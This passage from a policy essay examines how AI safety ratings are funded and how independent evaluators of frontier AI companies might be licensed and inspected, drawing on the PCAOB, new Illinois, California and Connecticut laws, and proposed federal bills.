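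There is less evidence that ratings make companies safer. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were also approaching. In the same edition, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, a finding Axios reported under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These were the four highest-ranked companies, so competition evidently mattered more to them than the prospect of a worse grade.

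### Ways to pay a rater

Donors can fund ratings that everyone can read, and the rater then doesn't need to please the companies it rates. But the rater may emphasise the risks its donors care about, or prefer dramatic grades that attract attention. Small projects can also lapse easily. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, last updated it in September 2025.

Investors and insurers could pay for subscriptions instead. Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use ratings to judge their exposure to AI risks, and that businesses could learn what liabilities they might take on by using a model. There is little public evidence that investors or insurers pay for AI safety ratings yet. Insurers have the clearer potential need because they must estimate the chance of a claim before setting a price.

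A subscriber who would lose money from a generous rating has good reason to want an accurate one. But an investor who owns shares in a developer might not want the public to see a downgrade. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. Subscribers may also want lenient ratings if a good rating relaxes the rules they face, as American life insurers did with private credit ratings.

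Subscriptions also create a conflict between income and openness, because investors do not have to pay for anything the rater makes public. As a compromise, the rater could publish its grades and reasons for free and sell more frequent updates or more detailed data.

Charging the rated companies would avoid this problem but repeat the arrangement that failed in credit rating before 2008. If nine developers shared the cost equally, each would provide 11% of the rater's income, compared with 2.5% for each of 40 investors. A developer also has more reason than an investor to stop paying because of a bad grade. Selling developers advice on how to improve their grades would make the conflict of interest worse.

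A pooled fund could pay for the same rating without letting any company withhold its share. It would not need to assign evaluators by lottery, because each rater grades every company. Contributors might try to influence the indicators, so the fund could give raters multi-year grants, let them set the criteria and support at least two raters that use different methods.

Companies can also help a rater without paying a fee. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) announced a new rating of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The company developed a list of risks for the rating with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and its other supporters include the model developers AI21 and NAVER. These partners helped identify the harms of most concern, although it is unclear whether they paid. The rating starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and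 leaves bias and manipulation for later. This is a sensible way to begin, but companies with models to sell helped decide what the rating measures first.

### Do ratings reward disclosure over safety?

A company that writes an excellent policy and ignores it could get a better grade than a careful company that publishes little. The raters largely accept this criticism. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. It does not grade the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. SaferAI would give a company credit for promising an outside audit even if the company then chose an incompetent auditor.

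xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising in its safety framework to share evaluation results. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices.

Ratings of written promises can also discourage honesty. When Anthropic loosened its promise to pause development, a reviewer for the 2026 index said that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, takes a more favourable view, arguing that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also warns that others may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. SaferAI gives "we may consider" a lower score than "we will", so a company that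 replaced an empty promise with an honest statement would probably lose points.

Stelling and colleagues reply that outsiders can hold a company only to commitments they can read, so a vague policy deserves a low score even if the company behaves well in private. This argument is convincing if the rating measures accountability, but weaker if readers treat the score as a measure of safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns businesses that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

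Raters depend less on documents when they test models directly. The AI Safety Index includes benchmark results and known incidents, and it gave xAI a failing grade on current harms partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another new rating, which found large differences in how models behave as agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst.

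But benchmarks do not show whether a company would delay a profitable release after finding a serious danger. To judge that, raters need the kind of non-public evidence that embedded evaluators see. A developer could let these evaluators answer a fixed set of questions for every rater, without releasing the underlying documents.

### The raters' values

The AI Safety Index gives existential safety one-sixth of the total score, and someone who doubts that AI threatens human survival would probably give it less. The index also marks companies on whether they answered the institute's survey and whether they endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The institute organised this statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A developer that sincerely believed a ban would make the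 world less safe would lose credit for not endorsing the statement.

Mistral, which came last with an F, told AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The grade gives Mistral an obvious reason to object, and the company also came near the bottom of Stanford's index, which has no domain for existential safety.

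The Future of Life Institute replies that leading researchers consider planning for existential risks urgent and that its reviewers come from different fields and regions. It also gives reviewers background on Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by the voluntary commitments common in the United States. But it concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

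The institute's values affect the grades more than they affect the order of the leading companies. Recalculating the published grades without existential safety raises Anthropic from a C+ to a B- but leaves the top four in the same order. A reader who rejects the institute's view of extinction risk can therefore still learn something from the order, but has less reason to accept the institute's claim that even the best companies are far from safe enough.

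Ratings of models also reflect values. Artificial Analysis gives refusing harmful requests more weight than answering harmless ones, because the harms it tests for are severe. A hospital whose staff need frank answers about poisons might choose the opposite weighting.

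## Licensing and inspecting the evaluators

Anyone can publish a rating, and readers can decide whether to trust it. A legally required evaluation needs stronger guarantees, because a developer could otherwise meet its obligation by hiring a friendly firm with no relevant skills. Some institution has to decide which evaluators are qualified, check their finished work and act when it is poor. Few such institutions existed for frontier AI in late 2026, though California and Connecticut had passed laws to start building them.

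### From application to appeal

Kalkar and colleagues propose a "designation and oversight body", which could be a public agency or a nonprofit. Applicants would first have to show technical skill, knowledge of the field they want to work in, and sound procedures for ensuring quality and handling conflicts of interest. The body would also check their security. Individual evaluators would need a professional certificate and would take proficiency tests, some of them hidden among their ordinary assignments. For example, an examiner could give them a model with a known hidden flaw to see whether they find it.

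Each designation would cover a defined kind of work. An organisation qualified to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking skills.

The body would then inspect finished evaluations, choosing some at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. Inspectors could accept the work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments while the body reviewed its designation. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, as a precedent for formal appeals, but say little about how an evaluator would appeal.

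Inspection raises p, the chance that someone discovers a softened finding. Suppose inspectors examine a fifth of all evaluations and catch half of the softened findings in them, so that p is 0.1. The evaluator in the earlier example would then gain $6 million from leniency, against an expected loss of $4 million. If inspectors examined every evaluation, p would be 0.5 and the expected loss would be $20 million. An overseer might manage to inspect all of 30 AI evaluations a year, though American company audits are too numerous for anyone to inspect them all.

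### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The PCAOB, the audit overseer whose support fee is a model for an AI levy, has inspected accounting firms for more than 20 years. A firm must register with it before auditing an American public company. Each year inspectors visit firms with more than 100 such clients, and they visit most others at least once every three years. They select some audits at random and others because they look risky, then read the working papers and question the staff.

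The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion. It reported 34% for 2021, 40% for 2022, 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024. The four largest American firms did better, with 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

An auditor can do too little work on accounts that are accurate, so these figures do not mean that 39% of the companies' accounts were wrong. Inspectors also look for risky audits, so the share of all audits with such failings is probably lower. Even so, a licence appears to be weak evidence that any particular audit is sound.

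Inspection seems to improve auditing. Some countries have refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, so in a 2016 study the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux was able to compare foreign auditors that were open to inspection with those that were not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

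Firms must not know in advance which audits inspectors will choose. KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections through former PCAOB employees it had hired, and its staff improved the working papers for those audits. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

The PCAOB can fine a firm, bar individuals from auditing or revoke a registration. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. But the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to fix problems but leaves clients unaware of them in the meantime.

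An inspector of AI evaluations could check fairly easily whether an evaluator tested the right model version, followed its plan and kept proper records. It would be much harder to judge whether a better evaluator would have found a danger that this one missed.

### The state laws

Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors. California will designate and register auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them.

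| Law | Who must be evaluated | Who approves evaluators | Financial independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The developer may pay, but not according to results |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | No operational or management dependence on the assessed party | The assessed party may pay market rates, but not according to results |
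| California AB 1405 | Nobody | The same agency keeps a register | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence | The audited company may pay reasonable compensation |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection | Unclear | Unclear |

Illinois was the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

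The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail but does not have to decide whether the models are safe, so a company could write an undemanding framework, follow it and pass. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", though AI safety has few of these, and must have experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety.

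Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Illinois's audit requirement for developers takes effect the same day, so developers there may have no list of California-approved evaluators to choose from when they hire their first auditors.

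The ban on "operational or management dependence" could have odd results. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but its embedded team works in Anthropic's offices and uses Anthropic's equipment. A strict agency might call that operational dependence, yet approve a consultancy that charged Anthropic market rates and used its own computers.

An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model then harmed someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not settle it. The change gives developers less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to volunteer for an audit.

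The companion law, AB 1405, bans unregistered auditors starting in 2029. The ban covers only audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so METR could probably test a model's ability to act autonomously without registering. To register, auditors must describe their qualifications and methods, but they take no exam. The agency may investigate complaints, and it may remove an auditor after giving it written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Neither California law sets up routine inspections, like the PCAOB's, of finished audits.

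Connecticut's pilot is voluntary. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations, and a research institute must evaluate the programme and make recommendations, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A company that passes an approved organisation's checks can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, says they will check AI products against safety standards set by the state. Fathom was also the source of SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

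### The federal bills

Congress had not passed a comparable law by 4 December 2026, when Transformer compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in what else they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
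- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a licensing law for private evaluators. As introduced in July, it would have required the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. It is unclear whether the revised bill keeps that schedule.

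An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected licensed IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since a small nonprofit could not survive a billion-dollar claim over an honest mistake. But immunity for careless work would reduce L, the evaluator's loss if someone exposes a bad report. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established best practice.

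Developers could choose to follow a federal law instead of the Illinois requirements, but only if Illinois officials accepted the federal law as at least equivalent. That law would need to include independent third-party audits, so a system in which only government staff tested models might not qualify.

### Shares, jobs and advice

The simplest conflict-of-interest rule, which Kalkar and colleagues endorse, bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own its shares directly. The Illinois Act bars the auditing organisation and the developer from having financial interests in each other, so Epoch AI, which invests in AI stocks, could not audit a developer whose shares it held. The Act also requires disclosure of any conflicts of interest among the individuals doing the audit, but does not say which conflicts disqualify them.

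Job moves between evaluators and developers are harder to regulate because both recruit from the same small group of people. AB 1405 bars people from auditing work for which they had significant responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. It also bars auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with the company during the audit. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it would have broken the second rule if the assessment had been a registered audit.

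Legislators dropped a 12-month ban on auditors joining companies they had audited, so an auditor can accept a job at one the day after finishing the audit. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between evaluators and developers. Barring staff from moving straight to a developer would make evaluation a less attractive career, though evaluation organisations could offset this by paying departing staff for part of the waiting period.

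Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts financial auditors. Some advice is unavoidable, since both Illinois and AB 1405 call for audit reports to suggest improvements. AB 1405 sensibly bars auditors from auditing anything they helped to design or run. Under this rule, SaferAI, which helped write G42's safety framework, could rate that framework but not audit it.

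Neither Illinois nor California requires companies to change auditors periodically. In financial auditing, the partner in charge of a public company's audit must step down after five years, but the firm can stay. A similar rule would suit frontier AI better than rotating whole organisations, because replacing the team leader at an evaluator with a dozen specialists is easier than establishing another evaluator.

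Political and ideological conflicts are the hardest to manage. Disclosure is less useful for them than for shareholdings, because nobody can quantify a belief. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have opinions about AI but want them to approach each evaluation without a preferred result. They call for more research on how to detect such bias.

### Who receives the full report

Under the design by Kalkar and colleagues, the developer and the designation body would receive every full report. A regulator or court would receive the full report if the developer had to correct something. A business that used the model would learn how it performed in that business, without seeing the developer's secrets. The public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator had tested, the overall result and its limitations.

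Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Inspectors also need the unredacted reports, because they cannot judge whether a conclusion has enough support if the developer has removed the evidence.

Illinois gives its officials much less access. The developer keeps the unredacted report and must publish a summary and a redacted version within 30 days of receiving it. It sends the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The officials enforcing the Act may therefore see no more than the public does. AB 1405 requires only that the auditor give the company a report and keep its records for ten years,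 and does not require publication.

### Disputes over access

In Illinois, auditors are entitled to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the Act's audit rules don't provide an arbitrator to decide what that means. If a developer refused to provide something, the auditor could report the refusal as a violation, since access is one of the requirements it is auditing, and the attorney general could then go to court. The developer can also make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes, which would slow a long technical review.

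The binding arbitration that Kalkar and colleagues propose would be faster. The designation body would first check that the evaluator's request was proportionate to the question and the risk. Kalkar and colleagues borrow this check from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers to show that they need the data they request from large online platforms and lets the platforms offer alternatives. Evaluators who mishandled confidential information could lose their designation. If a skilled IVO panel could not resolve a dispute about the findings themselves, the disagreement would stay on the record.

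Secure enclaves, protected computing environments that hide each side's material from the other, could prevent some of these disputes. In August 2026 AVERI published a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite run inside one. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, both sides first approved the code that would run. AVERI then supplied encrypted questions, which Google never saw, and Google supplied encrypted model weights, which AVERI never saw. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

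This kind of enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, but the legal agreements and code review took a lot of work. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all the code and Google's own services helped verify the enclave. The method also can't help an auditor who wants to interview employees or read internal messages.

### One overseer or several

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want the evaluation field to set up an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialities.

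Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing the work more finely. Legislators would decide which systems need evaluation, a standards body would define good practice, and research institutions would test the methods. Other bodies would certify individuals, designate and inspect organisations, and settle disputes. Evaluators would provide evidence, and regulators and courts would decide how to act on it.

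A single overseer can learn quickly, because inspectors who see a standard failing can tell the colleagues who write it. But anyone who captured it would control all the standards, inspections and penalties. Separate bodies are harder to capture but need more staff. Six bodies with 20 specialists each would need 120 people from a field that had only a few hundred in January 2026.

Separating appeals first would make sense, since a body that suspends an evaluator should not also decide whether the suspension was fair. Standards and inspection could share staff until the field grows. But evaluators should not control their own accreditation. American accounting firms used to review each other's work, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

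### Objections to licensing

At a hearing on AB 1405, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. The objection has some merit, although businesses have an interest in avoiding audits. If regulators approve today's methods, evaluators may keep using them after better ones appear, because following an approved method puts their licences at less risk.

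Regulators can reduce this risk by licensing people and procedures first and requiring particular methods only after researchers have validated them. Kalkar and colleagues propose this. They would also have evaluators say when no reliable method exists for a question. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke a licence if the evaluator's methods became obsolete. California's agency must review its criteria regularly, though the law sets no interval.

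Licensing can also shut out newcomers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered this and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000. With 500 auditors, each would owe $10,000 to $20,000. The bill also lets licensed accountants satisfy its independence rules by following their own profession's standards, which gives large accounting firms an advantage over new laboratories of AI researchers. Basing fees on income and allowing designation for a single speciality would help small evaluators.

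The most serious objection is that registration may give false assurance. California must state that registration is not an endorsement, but the law also requires auditors to put their registration number on their advertising. Customers may take a registered auditor's report as proof that a model is safe, when it may cover only the company's paperwork. The PCAOB's deficiency rates suggest that even experienced, regularly inspected auditors often fall short.

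This is a stronger argument for inspecting auditors and publishing the results than for leaving them unlicensed, because customers would know even less about an unlicensed auditor's work. Audit conclusions should also expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues propose, so that a developer can't use last year's audit to promote a model it has since changed.
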